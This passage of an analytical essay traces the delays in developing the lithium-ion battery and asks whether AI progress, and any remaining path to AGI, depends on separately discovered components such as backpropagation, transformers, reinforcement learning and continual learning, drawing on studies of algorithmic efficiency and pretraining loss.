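| Solar panels on the grid (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 55 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 29 |
| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 27 |
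| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 20 |

For all 13 technologies, the median was 18 years from invention to market and 32 years from invention to widespread use. For the nine that do not generate electricity, the medians were 12 and 27 years, the same as for the lithium-ion battery.

Gross and colleagues count the battery's development time from the cobalt oxide cathode, which fits their own definition poorly. The Oxford group tested that cathode opposite lithium metal, so its cell was not a lithium-ion battery. The first laboratory cell in which both electrodes host lithium dates from 1980, 11 years before the battery reached the market, and Yoshino's first cell with cobalt oxide dates from 1983, 8 years before. Even counting from Whittingham's proposal gives only 18 years, the median for the whole sample, so the battery was not unusually slow by any of these counts.

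The date of widespread use is less certain. If a battery lasts two years, consumers had 19.5 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion batteries in use in 2006 and 83 in 2016, the last year with data. The market was still growing in 2016, and a higher peak would move the 20% mark to a later year. 1998 could also be a reasonable date, because Gross and colleagues report that lithium-ion had reached half of all rechargeable battery sales by then.

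A larger problem is that they deliberately chose successful technologies. A rechargeable lithium-metal battery for phones could not appear in their sample, because nobody has yet made one that sells widely. The comparison shows that 12 or 18 years is ordinary for an invention that succeeds, but someone assessing Whittingham's proposal in 1973 could not have known that it would succeed.

### Where the 18 years went

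The table divides the time between Exxon's patent application and Sony's product according to what was missing.

| Period | Length | What was missing | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1973 to June 1980 | about 7 years | A high-voltage cathode that supplies the lithium | Discovery |
| June 1980 to December 1982 | 2.5 years | A cell that paired this cathode with a practical lithium-free anode | Combining known parts |
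| 1983 to 1985 | about 2.5 years | A compact, durable anode | Discovery |
| 1985 to 1991 | about 6 years | Prototypes, safety tests, investment and a production line | Engineering and business |

By this division, discovery took a little over half the time, engineering and business took a third, and combining known parts took the rest. But nobody was looking for the new cathode during much of the discovery period, because researchers who expected to use a lithium metal anode didn't need a cathode that already contained lithium. Goodenough moved to Oxford in 1976 and his group applied to patent the cathode in April 1979, so the search took three years at most.

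Yoshino read the Oxford paper 2.5 years after it was published. Reading it at once would have saved him less than two years, because he began studying polyacetylene only in 1981, and it would have brought forward a cell that he later abandoned. The final product would have come sooner only if he had then also turned to carbon sooner, and the carbon fibre that first worked for him was still in development.

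Other companies left the cathode unused for longer. According to Battery Technology, Goodenough's patent had been "collecting dust" for eight years when Sony asked for a licence. Asahi Kasei had been building cells with the same material for most of that time, so the eight years reflect other companies' lack of interest more than the technical delay.

The six years of engineering and business are also hard to divide. *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power* (Eisler, 2016) dates the start of Sony's work on this design to 1985, in its Energytec division. That is probably too early, because Sony Energytec did not exist under that name until 1986 and Sony saw Asahi Kasei's cells in 1987. If Sony needed the four years from 1987 to 1991, Asahi Kasei spent the other two building prototypes, testing their safety and looking for a way to manufacture the battery.

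### Why the anode mattered most

Chemists had to find two missing electrodes during the 18 years. One way to compare how much each one contributed to the delay is to imagine that chemists had found the first in 1973 and the second when they actually did, and then to swap the two.

If companies had had the cobalt oxide cathode in 1973 but no carbon anode, they would have paired it with lithium metal, and the cells would still have grown dendrites. The product would have been delayed until a safe anode arrived in 1985, as it was in fact.

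With petroleum coke but no cobalt oxide in 1973, Exxon could have used titanium disulfide prefilled with lithium. That cell would have worked without lithium metal but stored only about as much energy per kilogram as a good nickel–cadmium cell, so few customers would have had a reason to buy it.

A mass-market rechargeable lithium battery therefore required a safe anode, while the high-voltage cathode made the safe battery worth buying. The anode arrived after the cathode, so an earlier cathode alone would have changed little.

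### Which parts had to wait for others?

Very few of the parts depended on one another chemically. Whittingham's 1976 cell already contained lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate, the same salt and solvent the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists for Sony's first product. Reddy and colleagues say Sony also mixed in a second solvent, diethyl carbonate. Porous separators were also available, and according to Reddy and colleagues, separators caused much less trouble than the electrodes and electrolytes.

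Chemists could also have made both electrodes much earlier. Making lithium cobalt oxide for the positive electrode took only a furnace and two common carbonates, and a French group had studied the sodium version by 1973. The coke for the negative electrode was an ordinary industrial product.

Researchers could develop each electrode without waiting for the other, because they could test each one separately. Yoshino says researchers usually do this before assembling a complete cell. Lithium metal was too dangerous for a phone, but it was adequate as the other electrode in a laboratory test.

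The work on the complete cell did have to wait. Sony's engineers could not choose grain sizes, binders and safety devices until they knew which materials they would use. Crush tests also need a complete cell.

The discoveries were more strongly linked by motive. The failures of lithium metal gave chemists a reason to look for a host anode, and a host anode needed a higher-voltage cathode. Part of the delay was therefore the time it took to learn that lithium metal was unsuitable. Exxon's fires suggested this in the 1970s, but Moli was still building a business on lithium metal in 1988.

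Graphite anodes are another case of known parts that nobody had combined. The review *30 Years of Lithium-Ion Batteries* cites Yazami's 1983 paper on a reversible graphite electrode and two 1984 papers on ethylene carbonate electrolytes for lithium batteries. Dahn's group reported successfully combining graphite with ethylene carbonate in 1990, six years later. This gap did not delay Sony's first product, which used a coke anode.

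### Searching in series and in parallel

A simple model shows how much it matters whether researchers look for parts one after another or all at once. Suppose a technology needs four parts, each of which takes five years to find on average. If each search begins when the previous one ends, the expected total is 4 × 5 = 20 years.

Now suppose that four groups start together and that their searches are independent. Each search has the same chance of success every year, however long it has already lasted, so its length follows an exponential distribution. The technology is ready when the slowest search ends. With four searches running, the first success comes after 5/4 years on average. Three searches remain, and the next success takes another 5/3 years, then 5/2, then 5. The expected total is:

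T = 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 10.4 years

Nearly half of that time is spent waiting for the last part.

The carbon anode completed the set of essential parts in 1985, 12 years after Whittingham's proposal. That delay is closer to the 10.4 years expected for parallel searches than to the 20 expected for searches in series, but it is weak evidence that the searches ran in parallel. Both totals vary widely, with a standard deviation of 6 years in parallel and 10 in series, and a 12-year wait is only about 1.3 times as likely in parallel as in series. These figures also assume that each search takes five years on average. With an average of three years, four searches in series would be expected to take 12.

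The dates when people worked on each part are better evidence. Besenhard was putting lithium into graphite in 1974, while Exxon was still developing titanium disulfide. Basu applied for his first graphite patent five months after the Oxford cathode paper appeared. Yoshino started on his anode in 1981 without knowing which cathode he would use. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says the search for better cathodes ran "in parallel with the anode development". The record up to 1985 therefore looks like two overlapping searches, and the engineering had to come after both.

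The model still describes what happened poorly. Separators and a usable electrolyte existed in 1973, so only two essential parts were missing. With two parts, the expected time is 10 years in series and 7.5 years in parallel, so parallel work saves much less than it would with a longer list of missing parts.

The searches also affected each other. The cobalt oxide cathode supplied lithium, which let Yoshino use an anode that contained none, and the faults of polyacetylene led him to carbon. The chance of success also changed as portable electronics spread and more companies joined the search. Some parts worked only in combination with certain others. Graphite failed in propylene carbonate but worked in ethylene carbonate, so its discovery as an anode has no single date. The model also doesn't account for useful papers that the right person hasn't read.

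### Discoveries made at nearly the same time

Different groups often reached similar results within a short time of each other. *30 Years of Lithium-Ion Batteries* dates the Stanford paper on lithium–metal oxide cathodes to May 1980 and the Oxford paper to June. In Reddy and colleagues' list of patents, Basu's first application for a graphite anode comes seven months before one from Sanyo. Bell Laboratories built a cell with a cobalt oxide cathode and a lithium-free anode in 1986, a year after Yoshino's patent application for a carbon anode.

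Such coincidences suggest that a discovery did not depend on one person. Without the Oxford group, someone else might have found the cathode within a few years. That would make it hard to blame the delay on a shortage of brilliant ideas.

However, the coincidences are weaker than the dates suggest. The Stanford group was studying a different reaction in hot molten salt, and Bell Laboratories used the cathode that Goodenough's group had already published. Researchers read the same journals and responded to the same oil crisis, so their searches were not independent. Two discoveries a month apart in 1980 also do not show that either could have happened in 1973.

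The carbon anode is an exception. Basu, Yazami and Sanyo's researchers all worked on graphite, and Bell Laboratories had the right cathode but chose molybdenum dioxide for the anode. No other group is known to have had a carbon anode comparable to Yoshino's by 1985. If his group had missed it, the battery might have come noticeably later.

### The part that never arrived

An engineer listing the missing parts in 1975 would probably have put a safe lithium-metal anode first. More than fifty years after Whittingham's proposal, phones and ordinary electric cars still do not use one. Lithium-ion batteries succeeded because they used a carbon anode instead.

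The engineer would have been right that a rechargeable lithium battery needed an anode that could survive hundreds of cycles without starting a fire, but wrong to assume that the anode had to be lithium metal. A forecast based on progress with lithium metal would have been too optimistic in 1988, when Moli was supplying Japanese manufacturers, and too pessimistic after the 1989 recall, when Sony's product was two years away.

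The cathode could probably have been replaced as well. Michael Thackeray worked with Goodenough at Oxford in 1981 and 1982 on spinels, oxides with a three-dimensional network of channels for lithium. With colleagues, they published a paper on manganese spinels in April 1983. Manganese is cheaper than cobalt, and Reddy and colleagues say the spinel withstands heat better, although manganese dissolves into the electrolyte at high temperatures. Eisler reports that Thackeray's team later developed a stabilised 4 V version.

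Without cobalt oxide, battery makers might have had another high-voltage cathode about three years later. The two discoveries were not independent, because Thackeray had gone to Oxford to work with Goodenough. Still, the later cathode means that cobalt oxide was less indispensable than its use in the first product suggests.

In the model, alternatives shorten the wait. If either of two materials would work, and independent searches for each take five years on average, the first success comes after an average of 2.5 years. A list that names only one material for each function therefore tends to overestimate the delay.

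### How hindsight turns a search into a chain

The 2019 Nobel Prize makes it easy to tell the history as three steps: Whittingham's cathode, Goodenough's better cathode and Yoshino's anode. In *Before Li Ion Batteries*, Winter, Barnett and Xu (2018) similarly describe "a sequence of key discoveries" and acknowledge that they write with hindsight. The order is correct, but a historian can reduce the history to such a sequence only after learning which lines of research to leave out.

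Lithium battery development had many branches. Sony's battery used none of the fifteen cathode materials on Yoshino's list from the early 1980s. A historian writing in 1988 could have traced an equally direct path from Exxon's lithium-metal battery to Moli's.

Eisler describes the lithium-ion battery as the product of many strands of research and stresses how unpredictable its development was. One strand began in 1952, when Goodenough joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to work on the memory of a computer for American air defence. Nobody planning a lithium battery then would have funded this work, but it made him an expert on metal oxides. Because of that expertise, the Atomic Energy Commission later asked him to assess Ford's sodium–sulfur battery, which introduced him to battery research.

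Yoshino calls it "a miracle" that Fukui's theory, Shirakawa's polyacetylene and Goodenough's cathode came together when he could use them. Of the three, only the cathode ended up in the product. Polyacetylene was important to Yoshino's own path, but another chemist could have tested coke without it. Whittingham (2019) points out that all of today's lithium-ion batteries rely on the intercalation concept he used with titanium disulfide, though they no longer contain that material.

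Researchers had several ways to make a better cathode, but they still needed a safe anode. No lithium-metal battery became the standard for portable electronics, whatever its cathode.

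## Has AI advanced through separately discovered components so far?

AI has depended on a few ideas that had no affordable substitute, most clearly the method for training neural networks. But researchers attribute most of the progress they have measured to more computing power, better data and one major design change. Whether this resembles the lithium-ion battery's set of parts depends partly on how much an idea must save before it counts as necessary.

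Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and its weights are adjusted to improve the predictions. In later stages, called post-training, developers teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems.

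### Necessary parts and efficiency gains

An idea counts as a component here if later systems could not work without it. An idea that only lets developers reach the same result with less computing power is an efficiency gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction, noting that algorithmic advances use computing power more efficiently but can also enable "qualitatively new capabilities".

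Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a measure called the compute-equivalent gain, which helps to separate the two:

f = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

Suppose the old method needs f times the new method's budget to reach the same performance. If f is 2 at every scale, the new method is an efficiency gain, and anyone could do without it by doubling the budget. If f grows as systems get larger, doing without the new method takes an increasingly large multiple of its budget. If the old method can never reach the required performance, the new one is a component in the strict sense.

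Few ideas in AI pass the strict test. A method that cuts compute by a factor of a billion is in principle only an efficiency gain, but in practice nobody could build the system without it. It is therefore useful to ask whether each candidate had a substitute, and whether developers could have afforded enough extra compute to do without it.

### Five candidates

Backpropagation is the standard way to determine how a network should change its weights. It works backwards from the error in each prediction to calculate how much every weight contributed. Several researchers had found the underlying mathematics by the 1970s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could teach networks useful internal features.

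Backpropagation was necessary in practice. The simplest substitute is to change one weight at a time and see whether the error falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard estimate that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. About two of the six go into the prediction. Testing N weights separately takes N predictions, or about 2N² operations per token, N/3 times as many as backpropagation needs. For a network with a billion weights, that is more than 300 million times the compute. Cleverer substitutes change many weights at random and measure the combined effect, but their estimates are noisy, and no leading language model has been trained this way.

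It has also lasted. Ho and colleagues describe how in 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He cut its error rate by 60% by modernising other parts of the training, without making the network larger.

Graphics processors (GPUs) perform thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two GPUs and won the field's main competition by a wide margin. *AI Generations* (2025) attributes the start of the deep learning era partly to algorithmic work from earlier decades.

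Ordinary processors could substitute for GPUs. In 2012 Google researchers trained a network with about a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later a Stanford group trained one of similar size on three machines with GPUs. By the test above, GPUs were an efficiency gain, though one large enough to determine which laboratories could train networks of this size.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. It lets each token draw information directly from all the earlier ones. The leading design before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory), dates from 1997. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

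Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and compared their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, it needed 29 times as much. The researchers assume that no model can get below 1.9, and they find that the rest of the transformer's loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of 0.093. Going from 5.3 to 4.4 therefore takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute:

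((5.3 − 1.9) / (4.4 − 1.9))^(1/0.093) ≈ 27

The same improvement takes the LSTM about 100 times as much compute. Early transformers had an estimated advantage of about 350 times at 2023 compute budgets. The compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so LSTMs might have caught up in a little over four years, or longer because the gap keeps widening.

Counting operations probably understates the transformer's importance. An LSTM has to process tokens in order, which makes it hard to spread training over thousands of chips, so developers might not have been able to use the extra compute. But they would have had those years to find another design, such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Similarly, the cobalt oxide cathode was far better than its predecessor, but without it researchers might have found an alternative within a few years.

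Learning from human feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model produce answers people would prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version in 2017 for games and simulated robots. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights but lacked this training.

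Other kinds of training could at least partly replace training on comparisons. For example, developers can train a model on examples of good answers. *Back to the future*, a set of Stanford slides by Hashimoto, argues that simple algorithms with the right data go a long way at this stage. A useful assistant needed some training of this kind, but not necessarily training on comparisons.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most recent candidate. A model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025.

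This method needed good language models first. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge explains that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has almost nothing to learn from, while one that succeeds once in ten has plenty. Battery researchers could test a cathode opposite lithium metal before anyone had a good anode, but AI researchers could not show this method's value until they had good pretrained models.

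Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to ten times as much pretraining compute. *AI software progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises the same study as finding an improvement as big as the transformer's on some benchmarks. Ten times as much pretraining compute is affordable, so the estimate makes the reasoning method look like an efficiency gain that more pretraining could have replaced. But the estimate rests on particular benchmarks, and reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer.

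The timing doesn't show how much this one method mattered. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a speed-up in AI capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models, but notes that several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers were using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering. One of the four measures in the study showed no speed-up.

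In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on an index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, a single method had a visible effect twice. But the data are sparse, and many observers attribute Anthropic's speed-up to its use of AI coding agents.

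### A few large changes or many small ones?

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the algorithms for pretraining had improved. They started from a formula for a model's loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, the researchers let each weight and each token count for more every year. They fitted variants of this formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

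The formula treats algorithmic progress as smooth, so the result doesn't show whether that progress came from a few inventions or many. According to a paper by Gundlach and colleagues, the earlier estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. To investigate where such gains came from, the researchers removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the measured total gain since the LSTM was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

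They then estimated the gain from each change at 2023 compute budgets. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the last column are based on their logarithms.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

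The second change came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Both large gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at small compute budgets, a decade of algorithmic progress might amount to a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they give for hardware.

On this account, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions came from one invention becoming more valuable as budgets grew. The measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Modern transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, with no yearly improvement.

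However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures extend the measured trend far beyond it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an earlier version of the work as extrapolating across five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many smaller inventions. Their study does not cover reinforcement learning or other advances after 2023.

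For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a publicly known model design and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. All the designs were transformers, so the smaller factor is consistent with the finding that later changes to the transformer saved little compute.

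Patel and Han argue that compute savings are the wrong way to value many of these changes. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design has gone into preventing such failures. A change that prevents them may save no compute in a small experiment but still be necessary for a large model, so small experiments are likely to miss some components.

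Compute has mattered most at the leading edge. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

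Developers were already using the first four candidates by October 2022. A regression cannot measure the value of something that nearly all the models share, so these results describe progress after those ideas had spread. The study also provides little evidence about the fifth candidate, because the top model at the end of the period, GPT-4.5, was not a reasoning model.

Small improvements can still add up. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the American company matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times less compute, after many efficiency gains that compounded. Both small improvements and separate discoveries also appear in a smaller project, a public competition to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. In *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026), the evaluation organisation METR classified the competitors'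 contributions. The third record introduced a breakthrough called Muon, a new way of updating weights, but another deep idea didn't appear until the 58th. The list of records omits failed ideas, so it makes progress look more orderly than it was.

None of these shares is precise. Epoch AI collected estimates of how much less compute a given capability needs each year, and they ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 300. The best guess in its article is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses a different method and estimates 16 to 60.

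### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. As *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the sample, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The table takes the losses reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each one into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss).

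| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

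The steeper line is not enough to identify a new component. An invention that saves a fixed share of compute would lower the loss once, and the curve would then return to its old slope. A lasting change of slope could come from a stream of inventions, faster growth in compute, better data, or a method that helps more at larger scales. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate these causes.

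gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and trained a series of larger models. This would produce the same bend in the curve without any single major discovery. gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat rather than as an established fact.

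The measurements may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would affect comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. The article doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using a small sample.

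The flat part of the pretraining loss curve is more informative about separate discoveries than the steep part. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that this is because pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, which is one of the best candidates for a separately discovered component.

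### A chain of parts or one general method?

Each of the five candidates removed an obstacle the earlier ones had left, which supports calling them a chain. Backpropagation made large networks trainable, GPUs made the training affordable, and the transformer let developers use far more compute. Human feedback made the models useful to ordinary people, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks taught them to solve long problems. The last step also depended on the earlier ones, so this sequence is more like a chain than the discoveries of the battery's two electrodes were.

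*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) supports the other reading. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI developers use various methods, but that these mostly harness intelligence from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. On this view, later inventions made the process more efficient or its results easier to use. The studies of pretraining fit this view well for the years after 2017, when compute and data grew enormously and the basic design changed little.

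The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because an idea and the compute needed to use it can each be useless without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model of this kind, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only as far as the available training compute allows. If something like this model is right, nobody can cleanly separate the transformer's contribution to progress from that of the thousands of chips used to train it.

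Scaling one method describes pretraining since 2017 better than a series of separate discoveries does, but it describes the whole history less well. It leaves out the discovery of backpropagation, and it does not explain how o3 scored so much higher than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. The case that a component was necessary is strongest for backpropagation. Today's assistants also needed some form of post-training, although developers had several methods to choose from. The evidence that the transformer was irreplaceable is weaker, and GPUs made computing power cheaper but did not introduce it.

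## Does AGI still lack components of this kind?

Many researchers think AGI needs at least one component that nobody has found yet. They most often name continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without a new training run. Others expect present methods to reach AGI with ordinary improvements. Evidence from late 2026 does not settle the question. The newest models could get better at a game by practising it, and they made fewer elementary mistakes than their predecessors, but AI agents still did poorly at research whose results are hard to check.

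AGI here means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work.

### What researchers say is missing

A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, collects the abilities Hassabis has named in interviews. In January 2025 he mentioned reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking a task into subtasks and those into smaller ones. He also wanted systems to perform consistently and invent their own hypotheses. He said programs could already play Go at world-champion level, then asked, "But could a system invent Go?" In a podcast around the end of that year, he added continual learning and world models, meaning a general understanding of how the physical world behaves.

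Hassabis nevertheless said in January that AGI was probably three to five years away. The post finds this hard to reconcile with the list, because researchers have worked on some of these problems for decades.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used saxophone lessons in a 2025 essay to argue that learning on the job is important. A student plays a note, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Patel compared a language model to a series of students who each get one attempt. After each failure, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those instructions.

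Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that world models may need more fundamental advances. They cite Meta's IntPhys 2 test, in which a model watches a video and judges whether the events are physically plausible. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that he did not expect language models to disappoint economically, but that if they did, the most likely reason would be unreliability. He compared them to his Tesla, which seemed to do everything but was still far from dependable. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise much worse than people do, and that the field was returning to an age of research after an age of scaling.

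*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard illustrates the data efficiency problem with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 games played by people. At ten minutes a game, that is 18.5 years of continuous play, far more than a person needs to reach a similar level.

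Bouchard claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems, and concludes that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years. In reply, one reader offered to bet that neutral judges would find a 2025 model's videos more realistic than a 2023 model's. Another pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had reached human level on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. These replies are good evidence against "no progress", but they don't show whether further progress of the same kind would solve the problems.

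### A ten-part definition of AGI

People who agree about what current systems can do may still disagree about what is missing, because they mean different things by AGI. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Adam Khoja and colleagues tried to make the question measurable by defining AGI as a system that matches a well-educated adult in ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests.

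Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Most of the gain came from handling images and sound, from mathematics, and from a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the item that covers continual learning. These scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

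With equal weights, a system that has no long-term memory storage can still score 90%. *Continual Learning*, an essay about the definition, mentions a proposal by Fourati to replace the ordinary average with a measure built on the generalised mean:

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each x is the score for one ability. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls towards zero, M approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The table shows the effect for an imaginary system that scores 100% on the other nine abilities.

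| Score for long-term memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using the ordinary average assumes that memory is one useful ability among ten, while using the geometric mean assumes that it is an enabling component. The data can't show which assumption is right, because that depends on whether a system without long-term memory could do the work people want from an AGI. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model can't show this either, because it describes how people's test scores vary together, and a machine might do the same work with a different set of abilities.

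### The case that present methods suffice

Khoja and Hiscott sort future advances into three sizes, from smallest to largest: ordinary research and engineering; "standard breakthroughs", such as the method behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024; and "paradigm shifts", such as pretrained transformers. They think continual learning needs a standard breakthrough and that ordinary research and engineering will probably supply everything else in the ten-part definition.

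Their evidence is mostly the speed of recent improvement. On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. Some apparent reasoning failures also turned out to be errors in perceiving the image. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when given a written description of each problem instead of the picture.

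The next table compares their judgements with the abilities that others have called missing.

| Ability | Called missing or hard by | Advance needed, according to Khoja and Hiscott |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Hassabis, Patel, Bouchard | Standard breakthrough |
| World models and learning from video | Hassabis, LeCun, Bouchard | Ordinary research |
| Reasoning | Hassabis | Ordinary research, mainly on perception |
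| Reliability | Hassabis, Sutskever, Bouchard | Ordinary research, for the tendency to state falsehoods |
| Hierarchical planning | Hassabis, Bouchard | Not assessed separately |
| Generalisation | Sutskever, Bouchard | Not assessed separately |
| Data efficiency | Bouchard | Not assessed separately |
| Inventing hypotheses | Hassabis | Not assessed separately |

Half of these abilities are not listed separately in the ten-part definition. A system could therefore score above 95%, the threshold Khoja uses, and still not satisfy Hassabis or Bouchard. Khoja put the probability that a company would release a system with such a score at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

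Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument about continual learning in August 2025. He noted that models already learn from their context, and suggested that developers could train them to do this better or update their weights as they work. He called these ideas "very close to the ideas we have now".

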